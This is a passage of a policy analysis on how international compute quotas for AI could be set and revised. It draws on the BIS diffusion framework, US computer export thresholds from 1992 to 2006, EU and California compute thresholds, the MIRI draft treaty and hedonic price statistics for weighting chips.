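Every figure is an exact multiple of 15,825, which is very close to the TPP of an H100. The drafters apparently chose round numbers of H100s, adding 20,000 a quarter at first and 50,000 a quarter later, and converted them into TPP. By 2027 a company could have owned 320,000 H100s or about 84,000 GB300s.

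A company could subtract chips that broke, or that it sold or moved elsewhere, and replace them within its quota. For the country quota, BIS would only add up what it had licensed, so a country that used its whole quota in 2025 could not have replaced a chip that failed in 2026.

Company quotas were also separate from country quotas. A country with two approved companies could have held the equivalent of 690,000 H100s by 2027, almost 14 times the country quota, not counting small orders or the data centers of American cloud companies. So the country quota of 790 million TPP mainly limited buyers that BIS had not vetted.

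### Limits set as percentages

BIS set percentage limits for large companies based in the United States or a partner country. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), such a company could obtain a single authorization to build data centers in many countries if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries. It could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group, and an American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

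A quota set as a percentage of a company's total compute doesn't have to be scheduled years in advance, because it grows with the company. Under a 7% limit, a cloud provider with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have installed 140,000 of them in Brazil, or 280,000 if it doubled its total. These limits would have preserved the American lead in hardware at any scale, but they would not have capped the amount of compute in any country.

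The US government has since used the same approach. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 caps shipments of each chip to China and Macau at 50% of that chip's shipments to US customers. When American buyers move on to a newer chip, the cap on the old one stops rising. The cap therefore adjusts to sales without a review, but it limits each chip separately, not total shipments.

The framework also contained a threshold that could move without any action by BIS. Exporters needed a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, at first those trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. But a model was exempt if its developer had used less compute than it would take to match the best open model, meaning one whose weights anyone could download. The threshold could therefore rise whenever someone released a better open model, although calculating the new figure would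 have required estimates of training efficiency, which researchers disagree about.

### Why three years

The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS's rules to be "predictable" but also to have "the flexibility to be adapted", according to the preamble in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS explains in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that it wanted a three-year roadmap to give industry predictability while limiting the spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters "at any given time". It gave no figures for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were changing. BIS and the Departments of State, Energy and Defense were to review the allocations for those later years annually. That wording seems to exclude the figures for 2025 to 2027 from review, so a company could treat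 them as firm.

The words "at any given time" suggest that BIS cared more about how other countries compared with the frontier than about any absolute level of capability. By that standard, a fixed country quota gets stricter every year. If the computing capacity of the world's largest site kept doubling every seven months from January 2025 to the end of 2027, it would grow 35-fold while the country quota stayed at 50,000 H100s. The company quotas came much closer to keeping up in the first two years, rising eightfold while the largest site grew 11-fold. They fell far behind only in 2027, when they stopped rising.

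Over three years, the effective compute that a quota permits can therefore grow by a factor of between 27 and 1,000 while the quota becomes 35 times smaller relative to the frontier. BIS was concerned with both capability and relative position, since its announcement mentions chemical and biological weapons and also American leadership. A single number could not serve both aims for three years.

To hold capability steady, BIS would have had to publish a falling series of quotas. If the true rate of software progress lies between 3-fold and 10-fold a year, 5.5-fold is a reasonable forecast. Under that forecast, the country quota would have dropped from 790 million TPP to 144 million after one year, 26 million after two and under 5 million, or about 300 H100s, after three. The quota could still have been wrong by a factor of six in either direction by the third year, but an unchanged quota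 would have been wrong by a factor of 27 to 1,000.

Export licensing can't enforce a series of falling quotas, however. BIS can refuse to license more chips, but it can't make a country give back the ones it has. Enforcing a falling quota would require a treaty that lets inspectors make owners switch chips off.

### Objections and withdrawal

Companies including Nvidia opposed the framework as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The Cato Institute argued in its public comment that American developers learn from data on how people around the world use their models, and that limiting the models' spread would deprive them of that data. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected that the framework divided the world into two tiers, with a small group of countries dominating the rest, and said it might produce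 the opposite of what the administration intended. The think tank IAPS supported using chips to steer the spread of AI, because every major AI company needs them to train and run its models (IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*).

The opponents objected to the quotas themselves, not to the length of the roadmap, so more frequent reviews would not have won them over. Such reviews might have helped with a related complaint, since a country with the same quota as 100 others has less reason to resent it if it can expect a larger one next year.

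On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework and called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had only begun to rescind the rule. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and officials had instructions to ignore it. Many accounts nevertheless describe the announcement as the rescission of the rule.

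BIS took a long time to replace the framework. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a new rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. BIS formally removed most of the framework only on November 19, 2026, in a rule that also added a new limit in the same unit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply chips that they know a data center will use to give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

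The formal removal came 18 months after the announcement. In that time, software progress multiplies effective compute by about 5 if the yearly gain is threefold and by about 32 if it is tenfold. A single government took that long to delete quotas it had already stopped enforcing, so a treaty that relied on ordinary rulemaking to change its numbers could not keep to a review every few months. The delay probably overstates the difficulty somewhat, because the department had little reason to hurry once it had stopped enforcement.

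The case shows that officials can write a workable quota in TPP, with a schedule and exemptions, but that a published schedule binds nobody if the next government can cancel it. A developer who planned a data center in January 2025 around the company quota for 2027 was relying on a figure that was dropped four months later. Other countries had not negotiated the quotas, so they had no agreement to defend when Washington dropped them. The case offers no evidence on how well three-year quotas work in practice, because exporters never had to apply them and enforcement ended before the first annual review was due.

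### A quota defined by its growth rate

Governments can also publish a rule for calculating future quotas instead of the quotas themselves. *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario and policy proposal by the team behind AI 2027, has countries slow AI development through an agreement that still lets hardware grow. They confine AI-run industry to closely monitored special zones and cap the growth of robots and compute. The scenario has countries cap production at "'only' 4x annual growth", though some summaries of the plan give the cap as one doubling a year. After three years, fourfold annual growth permits 64 times as much, whereas annual doubling permits 8 times as much.

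The wording leaves some doubt about whether the fourfold limit applies to yearly production or to the total number of chips. Suppose a country owns 10 million chips and made 4 million of them in the past year. If the limit applies to production, the country can make 16 million in the next year and end with 26 million. If it applies to the total, the country can end with 40 million. After a few years, both versions allow the total to grow about fourfold a year, because production that quadruples every year soon makes the total quadruple too. The scenario gives the United States a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, which suggests that governments would check the total. Five billion is about 250 times the number of frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count.

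A cap that allows fourfold growth would barely restrain today's industry, since the world's total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year that Li measured. The cap is meant for a later period, when robots build factories and more robots, and companies want far more hardware than the agreement allows. In the scenario, companies trade permits under the cap, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Reviewers could also use the permit price to check whether the cap has any effect, since permits would cost almost nothing if it had none.

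With a yearly growth factor r for hardware and s for software, the effective compute that the quota permits after t years is:

**starting quota × (r × s)^t**

If the cap lets hardware grow fourfold a year (r = 4), effective compute can grow 12-fold a year with threefold software progress and 40-fold with tenfold progress. Parties who want effective compute to grow by a factor h each year should set r = h / s, where s is the yearly factor of software progress. For fourfold growth in effective compute, hardware may grow by only a third each year if software improves threefold, and must shrink by 60% a year if software improves tenfold. Unless the parties also control software, a growth cap therefore depends on a forecast of software progress, just as a falling schedule does, and errors in the forecast compound in the same way. Plan A tries to control software by making developers share their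 research and by nearly halting improvement in AI's cognitive abilities around 2035.

Growth caps suit parties who want to preserve a ratio. If the United States and China start with chips in a ratio of nine to one and both grow fourfold a year, the ratio stays the same and nobody has to switch off a chip. But every chip counted in the first year entitles its owner to 64 chips three years later, so each side would rush to build before the count. The parties could discourage this by basing the count on a past date for which they already have sales records. China would also want a different formula for robots than for chips, because a cap based on existing numbers would preserve its lead in robots, while one based on population would reduce it.

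### If the agreement breaks down

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, objects that letting compute grow while the agreement holds back software makes the agreement's collapse more dangerous. Developers would keep accumulating chips they were not allowed to use fully. If the agreement then failed, they could apply all of that hardware to AI research at once.

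Davidson's concern is greatest if AI research is limited by compute. Without any agreement, AI systems that improve their own software might run short of chips for experiments, which would prevent runaway progress. In his example, the risk of human extinction in that case is 10%. Fourfold growth each year for three years would end the shortage by giving developers 64 times as many chips. If the agreement then failed, it could cause an explosion in capabilities that would not otherwise have happened. If research is limited mainly by ideas, extra chips speed it up less and the objection is much weaker.

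Plan A's answer to a breakdown is that the United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's compute. The cap on robots supports this threat, because a country with fewer robots would take longer to rebuild its chip factories. But the growth allowed under the compute cap makes the threat harder to carry out. After three years of growth at the maximum rate, an attacker would have to destroy more than 98% of the other side's chips to return it to its original compute. If the attacker missed a tenth of the chips, the other side would still have over six times its original compute.

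A better defense of the plan is that speed may not be the main source of danger. Researchers would use the years of slower progress to learn how to make AI systems safe, and a fast explosion that starts with good safety methods might be less risky than a slower one that starts without them. No one knows how much they would learn, so the parties should not rely on this alone. They could keep most of the benefit at less risk by lowering the growth cap whenever they hold software back. If hardware grew 1.3-fold a year during a three-year pause in software, developers would end the pause with 2.2 times as many chips as they had at the start, instead of 64 times as many.

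Slower growth has a drawback too, since it could weaken voters' support for the agreement. Under Plan A, the economy grows by more than 80% a year from 2033, and American citizens each receive a dividend of $45,000 in 2032, which gives them a strong reason to support the agreement. The plan's main alternative, Plan S, is a nearly complete pause of unspecified length, which would leave much less tinder but also much less wealth to distribute.

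Another objection to Plan A is that it lacks procedures for making joint decisions. Although a formula sets the growth cap's new number each year, governments would still have to agree on the starting quotas and on what counts as a robot, and later on when to slow AI's cognitive progress and when to lift the restrictions. They would also need a way to change the growth rate if safety research went better or worse than they expected. The scenario relies heavily on verification, and by 2037 it has lie detectors that work reliably on both people and AI systems, which make cheating very difficult. They could reveal that a government was hiding chips, but two honest governments can still disagree about whether next year's cap should be fourfold or twofold. Unless the agreement provides a way to settle that disagreement, the old rate stays in force and the permitted compute quadruples again.

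## Letting a standing body change the number

An agreement can prepare for such disputes by giving one body the power to change the number without a new treaty or law. The longest record of this comes from US computer export controls, under which presidents have revised a limit on computing power since the early 1990s.

### US computer exports, 1992 to 2006

From 1992, US companies needed a license to export any computer above a set speed. Officials rated speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure they calculated from the machine's design. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, and most of the later argument was about tier 3, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, traced the changes for Congress, and two audits, GAO's *Export Controls*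 (2000) and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), supply further dates and figures. Where civilian and military buyers in tier 3 faced different thresholds, the table gives the civilian one:

| Announced | License threshold | Increase | Time since last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | – | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7× | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7× | About 2 years |
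| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8× | 42 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6× | 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4× | 7 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0× | 4 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2× | 12 months |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit | 49 months |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling every year on average. Ordinary computers were catching up with the old limits. Most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 31 to 62 times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992. An unchanged export threshold therefore becomes stricter over time, because it starts to cover machines that anyone can buy, while an unchanged compute quota becomes looser.

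From 2000, the threshold rose faster than chip speeds. In August 2000, officials chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. That figure relied on industry forecasts for the following six months, but the president replaced it after four months. In January 2002, officials chose 190,000 to allow exports of servers with 32 processors. These servers had four times as many processors, each not quite twice as fast, so most of the increase came from using a bigger machine as the standard.

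### The waiting period

Congress tried to slow the process with a law in November 1997. The president had to justify each change in a written report, and changes to a separate threshold for advance notice could take effect only six months later. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department about any planned sale to tier 3 above that threshold, and the sale needed a license if one of the reviewing departments objected within 10 days.

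The license threshold rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, but the notice threshold stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. For those six months, officials could still stop individual sales between the two thresholds. A quota body could likewise apply a higher limit immediately but require notice of each use of the extra allowance for the first few months.

The waiting period did little to space out the revisions. President Clinton announced the February 2000 increase on the day the previous waiting period ended, and the August increase 16 days after the next one ended. The 2002 increase took effect about two months after its announcement.

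### The auditors' criticisms

The law required each report to cover whether other countries could supply computers between the old and new thresholds, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect US security. GAO found that the August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses, although a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also found that the next increase was inadequately justified.

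The January 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry coalition. The president's report named ten companies that would be selling 32-processor servers based on a new Intel chip by early 2002. When GAO contacted them, only one was making such a server, and a market research firm had no record of any shipped in the first quarter. Demand was also small. Exporters applied for only 16 licenses at or above the old threshold in 2001, and Commerce approved all but one.

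Defense officials told the auditors that the administration had based the new level on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on military uses. Yet computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The United States also acted alone, as its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, kept their threshold at 28,000 MTOPS.

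The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but defended its conclusion, arguing that nobody could control these computers effectively any longer because buyers could link many weaker machines into a cluster. There was good evidence for this. By 2000, clusters built from ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. But an October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that clusters did not match the capabilities of a single powerful machine, and experts had told the auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

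GAO's objections had little effect, because a poor report did not invalidate an increase. Every change in the table raised the threshold, and companies that wanted to export more had supplied much of the evidence. A quota body would hear from the same kind of companies. The parties could strengthen its reports by making any increase lapse unless independent auditors confirm that the body answered every required question.

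### Ten years to change the unit

Officials could raise the MTOPS threshold within months but needed a decade to replace MTOPS itself. A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor measure. The metric depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out the speed of memory and of the connections between components. Experts who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. GAO recommended a panel of experts in 2000, and Commerce convened one in 2004. The Wassenaar countries agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the US rule appeared in April 2006, according to the Federal Register's *Industry and Security Bureau April 24, 2006* (2006).

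Part of the delay was legal, because Congress had written MTOPS into its 1997 law. The Commerce Secretary told the auditors in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would require changing the law. A quota agreement should therefore let the standing body propose a new unit as well as a new number.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. It gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The president's report described it as more accurate and easier to calculate.

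The switch also loosened the controls. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions, and under the new threshold all but one could have gone to countries such as China and Russia without a license. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticizes the agencies for not documenting why they chose 0.75 over other values. The Defense Department replied that a full analysis of military uses was impractical because computing changed so fast. When parties to a quota change its unit, they should convert the old limit first and decide separately whether to raise it, because otherwise few people will notice an increase.

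### Thresholds in AI laws

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 each set a compute threshold and provide a way to revise it. A developer that exceeds the threshold takes on extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but neither law caps compute.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation it adopts under powers granted in the original law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If software progress is tenfold per year, the threshold would be out of date by a factor of 3.2 after the full six months, and drafting and consultation would add to the delay.

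California's threshold of 10^26 operations is harder to change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. A bill passed in an ordinary session takes effect the following January, so a recommendation made in January would normally take about a year to become law.

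Both numbers were probably still in place in December 2026. California's first recommendations were not yet due, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, issued almost a year after the Act entered into force, still used 10^25. An outdated number does less harm in these laws than in a quota. In the EU, the threshold creates only a presumption, and regulators can also consider a model's capabilities and number of users. A quota that bans training above a limit lacks this flexibility unless its drafters add it.

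### Reasons to raise the number and reasons to lower it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why technical progress can justify either lowering or raising a threshold. Better training methods let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But they also let smaller companies and universities train models that once required a large laboratory. This is a reason to raise the threshold, because more developers then exceed it, many of them without the staff to meet its requirements, and the regulator has more models to supervise.

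Cheaper hardware only lets more developers afford a training run of a given size. Experience can also justify raising the threshold, because a regulator that set it low as a precaution may learn that the models just above it are harmless. If society also gets better at defending itself, for example against AI-assisted hacking, a threshold that fell as fast as software improved would be stricter than necessary.

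*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how quickly the number of covered models could grow. It projects the world's total AI compute, estimates the share that will go to training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, about 30 public models had used more than 10^25 FLOP. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median forecast is 81, up from two. The data cover only notable models, so the true numbers could be higher, although some of the models will never be offered in Europe.

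A regulator who wanted to keep supervising about 15 new models a year would have to raise the threshold as fast as the largest training runs grow. One who wanted to keep catching models of the same capability would have to lower it as fast as software improves. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, with the largest runs growing fivefold a year, the two policies diverge quickly:

| What stays constant | Threshold after one year | Threshold after three years |
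|---|---|---|
| Distance from the largest run | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Capability, software progress 3× a year | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Capability, software progress 10× a year | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |

Under the EU law, the Commission could defend either raising or lowering the threshold. The Commission must keep it in line with "the state of the art", and the law is meant to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which Heim and Koessler read as a group that changes over time. On that reading, the threshold should rise. But the law also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold, and those are the main argument for lowering it.

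Much of the case for raising a reporting threshold does not apply to a ban. If 165 models exceed a reporting threshold, raising it reduces the number of reports the regulator has to review. But a ban on dangerous training matters more when 165 developers can afford to exceed it than when only two can. A quota agreement should therefore state what its limit is meant to hold constant. Otherwise, a standing body could raise the limit simply because too many companies have reached it.

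### Fixed values and moving values

Heim and Koessler describe how a law can keep a threshold current by fixing a value and telling a regulator to update it, as the EU did. The United States did the same in its 2023 executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler suggested that officials consider at least every couple of months whether that threshold needed updating. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

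Alternatively, a law can define the threshold by a formula that updates automatically, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would keep the regulator's workload steady. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year through 2028. But a single company could change everyone's obligations by training a model with ten times as much compute as any before. Rivals' planned models could then drop below the threshold without becoming any safer. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even a threshold that updates automatically.

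That rule would also fail as a quota, because the quota would cap the largest run. A quota equal to the largest run of the past year would never rise, and one set at a tenth of it would fall tenfold every year, whatever happened to the technology. A moving quota has to follow something it doesn't directly determine, such as measured software progress.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 combines fixed values with a standing body that can change them quickly. Its limits are:

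| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Owning a group of connected chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts FLOP as 16-bit equivalents or as total operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so developers can't get a larger allowance by training with lower-precision numbers.

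A technical body under a Director-General would propose changes to these limits. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the body, and each member could veto its decisions. If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits or the permitted cluster size, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. In 30 days, the compute needed for a given capability falls by only about 10% if progress is threefold per year, and by about 17% if it is tenfold, so this procedure keeps up with progress far better than any other in this section.

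The draft keeps these changes separate from amendments to the treaty itself, which need the Council's consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction and has an easier procedure for technical changes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended and has adapted through conferences every five years. The MIRI draft would hold conferences every three years, though its commentary says the interval may need to be shorter. The technical body could inform changes to the limits by testing models trained under the agreement to see what a given amount of compute now achieves.

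### Why the starting values are low

The ban at 10^24 FLOP would have covered models that already existed, though people could go on using them. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the threshold starts this low mainly because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and developers learn what a model can do only after training it. The post also argues that current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities, including automated AI research.

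The limit also has to account for progress before the agreement starts, which in the post's scenario is one to two years after drafting. After two years of threefold annual progress, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 at the time of drafting. With tenfold annual progress, it would achieve what took 10^26, which only two public models had passed as of April 2025. A limit that looked very cautious in 2025 could then permit models about as capable as the best of that year.

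Low limits are harder to enforce, as the post acknowledges. Inspectors are more likely to notice a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips than one of 10^24 on 1,000. A hidden group of 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, even at full speed throughout. But after two years of progress, the same chips could match the original result in 81 days if software improved threefold a year, or in about a week if it improved tenfold. The cluster limit therefore needs revision as well.

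The approval range gives the parties some protection if they are slow to revise the ban. US and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, so either government can refuse one that worries it. If better software makes training three times as efficient each year, it would take 4.2 years before a run too small to need approval could match what 10^24 FLOP achieved at the start. At tenfold a year, it would take two years. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, and these periods would be longer if that restriction worked.

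The veto lets one government block a cut, which is a weakness in a consensus rule that the draft's commentary presents as protection against pressure to relax the limits. If the Director-General lowered the limit to 3 × 10^23 FLOP and China or the United States withheld approval, the limit would return to 10^24 after 30 days, while training methods kept improving. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could then impose the same cut again.

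The parties could instead let emergency cuts stand until both governments agreed to lift them. Each government would then worry about a Director-General who favored the other side, since removing the Director-General also requires both to agree. A less risky option is to write a schedule of reductions into the agreement and require consensus to depart from it. If the governments deadlocked, the number would keep falling at the rate they had already accepted.

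## Correcting for chip quality with the methods of price statistics

A schedule of cuts works best if its unit measures the same thing for every chip. Total processing performance (TPP) does not, because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. Statistical offices have faced a similar problem with computers. Suppose a new computer costs $1,000, the same as last year's, and does 50% more work. An office that compares only the two prices records no change, but the buyer now pays a third less for the same work. To measure inflation, the office has to separate changes in price from changes in quality. A quota body could use the office's methods for doing this to count chips by quality.

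### Matched models and hedonic regression

The simplest method tracks the prices of unchanged products. A statistical office records the price of a particular computer in January and again in February, does the same for many other models, and averages the changes. This matched-model index reflects improvements only if sellers cut the prices of old models when better ones arrive. If last year's computer drops from $1,000 to $667 when the new one comes out, the index falls by a third, as it should. If the old computer stays at $1,000 until the shop stops selling it, the index doesn't change.

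A hedonic regression compares different models with one another. It explains each product's price by its characteristics and the date:

**ln P = a + b₁ ln X₁ + b₂ ln X₂ + … + d × D + e**

P is the price and each X is a characteristic, such as speed or memory. D is a dummy variable, which is 0 for prices from the first period and 1 for prices from the second. The coefficients mean the following:

- a sets the general level of prices in the first period.
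- Each b is the percentage by which price rises when that characteristic rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If b is 0.5 for speed, a chip twice as fast costs 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as much.
- d is the change in log price that the characteristics don't explain, or the price change at constant quality. If d is −0.438, the same quality costs e^−0.438 = 0.645 times as much as before, a fall of about 35%.
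- e is whatever remains unexplained for each product.

With more than two periods, every period after the first has its own dummy and its own d.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP, adopted a hedonic price index for computers at the end of 1985, drawing on research by IBM economists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the producer price index, which tracks the prices that US producers receive. Its usual method was to ask manufacturers how much an improvement had cost them and subtract that from the new price, which works badly when the better product is also cheaper to make. BLS (1990) describes a pilot study, begun in 1987, that tested several alternatives for computers. The agency chose a version without time dummies, according to BLS's *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*. It estimated the value of each feature from prices at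 a single date and used those values to adjust the price of a new model. BLS has applied hedonic methods to few other products because it lacks the staff and the data (BLS's *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)*).

### The microprocessor dispute

BLS kept the matched-model method for microprocessors, the main chips in ordinary computers. Its price index for them fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argued that most of this slowdown was measurement error, since chip performance had kept rising by about 29% a year.

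They traced the error to Intel's price lists. Intel cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters of its launch. It did so for only about 20% of the chips it introduced from 2010 to 2012. Intel may have stopped cutting prices, or it may have given large customers discounts that the lists didn't show. Either way, a matched-model index built on those lists would miss the gains that came with new chips.

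The economists collected Intel's wholesale list prices for 373 desktop chips and found performance scores for 177 of them. The scores came from SPEC, a nonprofit organization that times computers on standard tasks. For each pair of neighboring years they regressed log price on log SPEC score and a dummy for the second year. They used only the first four quarterly prices of each chip, because later list prices were the least reliable. For the four pairs from 2009–10 to 2012–13, the dummy coefficients were −0.438, −1.027, −0.450 and −0.251. These add up to −2.166, or −0.54 a year, and e^−0.54 is 0.58, which gives an average fall of 42% a year. The yearly falls, at constant quality, were:

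| Period | Official index | Regression on SPEC scores | Regression on technical characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 48% | 42% | 41% |
| 2004–2009 | 26% | 46% | 18% |
| 2009–2013 | 6% | 42% | 14% |

The last column replaces the SPEC score with seven technical characteristics, including clock speed, the number of processor cores and power use. Clock speed stopped rising after 2004 because chips were overheating, and Intel instead improved performance mainly by adding cores and improving their design. Byrne and colleagues concluded that the seven characteristics missed much of this improvement and that statisticians should measure what a chip does for its user.

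BLS economists repeated the analysis and got a similar result, a fall of 45% a year. But they objected to its SPEC score, which mainly measures how fast a chip completes one task at a time. Three Intel chips with almost the same score cost $117, $339 and $999, because the more expensive ones had more cores and could do more tasks at once. When the BLS economists used SPEC's score for many simultaneous tasks instead, the fall shrank to 30% a year, although Byrne and colleagues had reported that this score made little difference. With both scores and seven technical characteristics, it shrank to 9%. The economists then ran all 512 combinations of these nine variables. The average fall was 14%, and no other combination gave a fall as large as the first score alone.

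Byrne and colleagues had a good argument against the lowest estimates of how fast quality-adjusted prices fell. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and because the chips were also improving, the quality-adjusted fall should be larger. But that average covers only chips with SPEC scores, and it may have fallen partly because more of the cheaper chips had scores in later years. Among chips without scores, the average introductory price fell only from $198 in 2000–2004 to $170 in 2010–2013. The true rate is probably between 9% and 45% a year, which is a wide range for a treaty to rely on. After three years, a dollar would buy 1.3 times as much quality at the lower rate and 6 times as much at the higher one.

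BLS accepted that its index had understated the fall, but by much less than Byrne and colleagues thought. It began using a hedonic model for desktop microprocessors with data for January 2018, a change announced in *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes*. The model includes a different performance score, and a statistical procedure chooses the other variables by how well they predict prices left out of the estimate. The model estimated that prices fell about 11% a year from 2009 to 2017. BLS has continued to work on the problem. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, note that microprocessor prices still change mainly when new products replace old ones, which makes the quality adjustment especially important.

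The matched-model method has the same weakness for AI services. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared prices for 3,208 AI models and found that they fell about 10% a year by the matched-model method and 52% after adjusting for quality.

### Turning coefficients into quota weights

A statistical office wants d, the price change at constant quality. A quota body would want the b's, which show how much buyers value each characteristic. It could use them to give every chip a weight relative to a reference chip r:

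**weight = (speed / speed_r)^b₁ × (memory / memory_r)^b₂ × (bandwidth / bandwidth_r)^b₃ × (power / power_r)^b₄**

On a fixed date each year, the body would estimate the b's from recent prices and publish a table of weights. An owner would multiply the number of chips of each model by that model's weight and add the results.

The body should make the b's add up to 1 instead of using them exactly as they come out of the regression. A chip with double the speed, memory, bandwidth and power draw of another would then count exactly as much as two of the lesser chips. In Byrne and colleagues' estimates for 2007 to 2012, the coefficient on performance was about 2.6, so a chip with twice the performance cost six times as much. If the body took its weights from those prices, an owner could exchange one fast chip for six chips half as fast and end up with three times the total speed.

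Suppose the coefficients are 0.5 for speed, 0.2 for memory size, 0.4 for memory bandwidth and −0.1 for power draw, which is negative because electricity costs money. Chip A is built for training and chip B for running large models. The table gives their characteristics as multiples of the reference chip's:

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4 | 1 |
| Memory size | 2 | 4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 | 4 |
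| Power draw | 2 | 1 |
| Weight by speed alone | 4 | 1 |
| Quality weight | 2.83 | 2.30 |
| Chips allowed by a quota of 100,000, by speed alone | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips allowed by a quota of 100,000, by quality weight | 35,400 | 43,500 |

For chip A, the quality weight is 4^0.5 × 2^0.2 × 2^0.4 × 2^−0.1 = 2.83. A quota that counts only speed would treat chip B as no better than the reference chip, even though chip B has four times the memory. The quality weight corrects that, but it also lets an owner who buys only chip A have 41% more speed than a speed-only quota would. Governments worried mainly about large training runs would not want that increase. The weight is based on prices, which reflect what buyers will pay for and may not reflect what governments fear.

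The parties could reasonably leave power out, because its negative coefficient creates a small loophole and is hard to estimate. Doubling a chip's power draw would cut its weight by 7%, so wasting electricity would make a chip count for less. The coefficient was consistently negative in BLS's regression with nine variables but changed sign at least once in Byrne and colleagues' regressions on technical characteristics.

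### Simple conversion ratios

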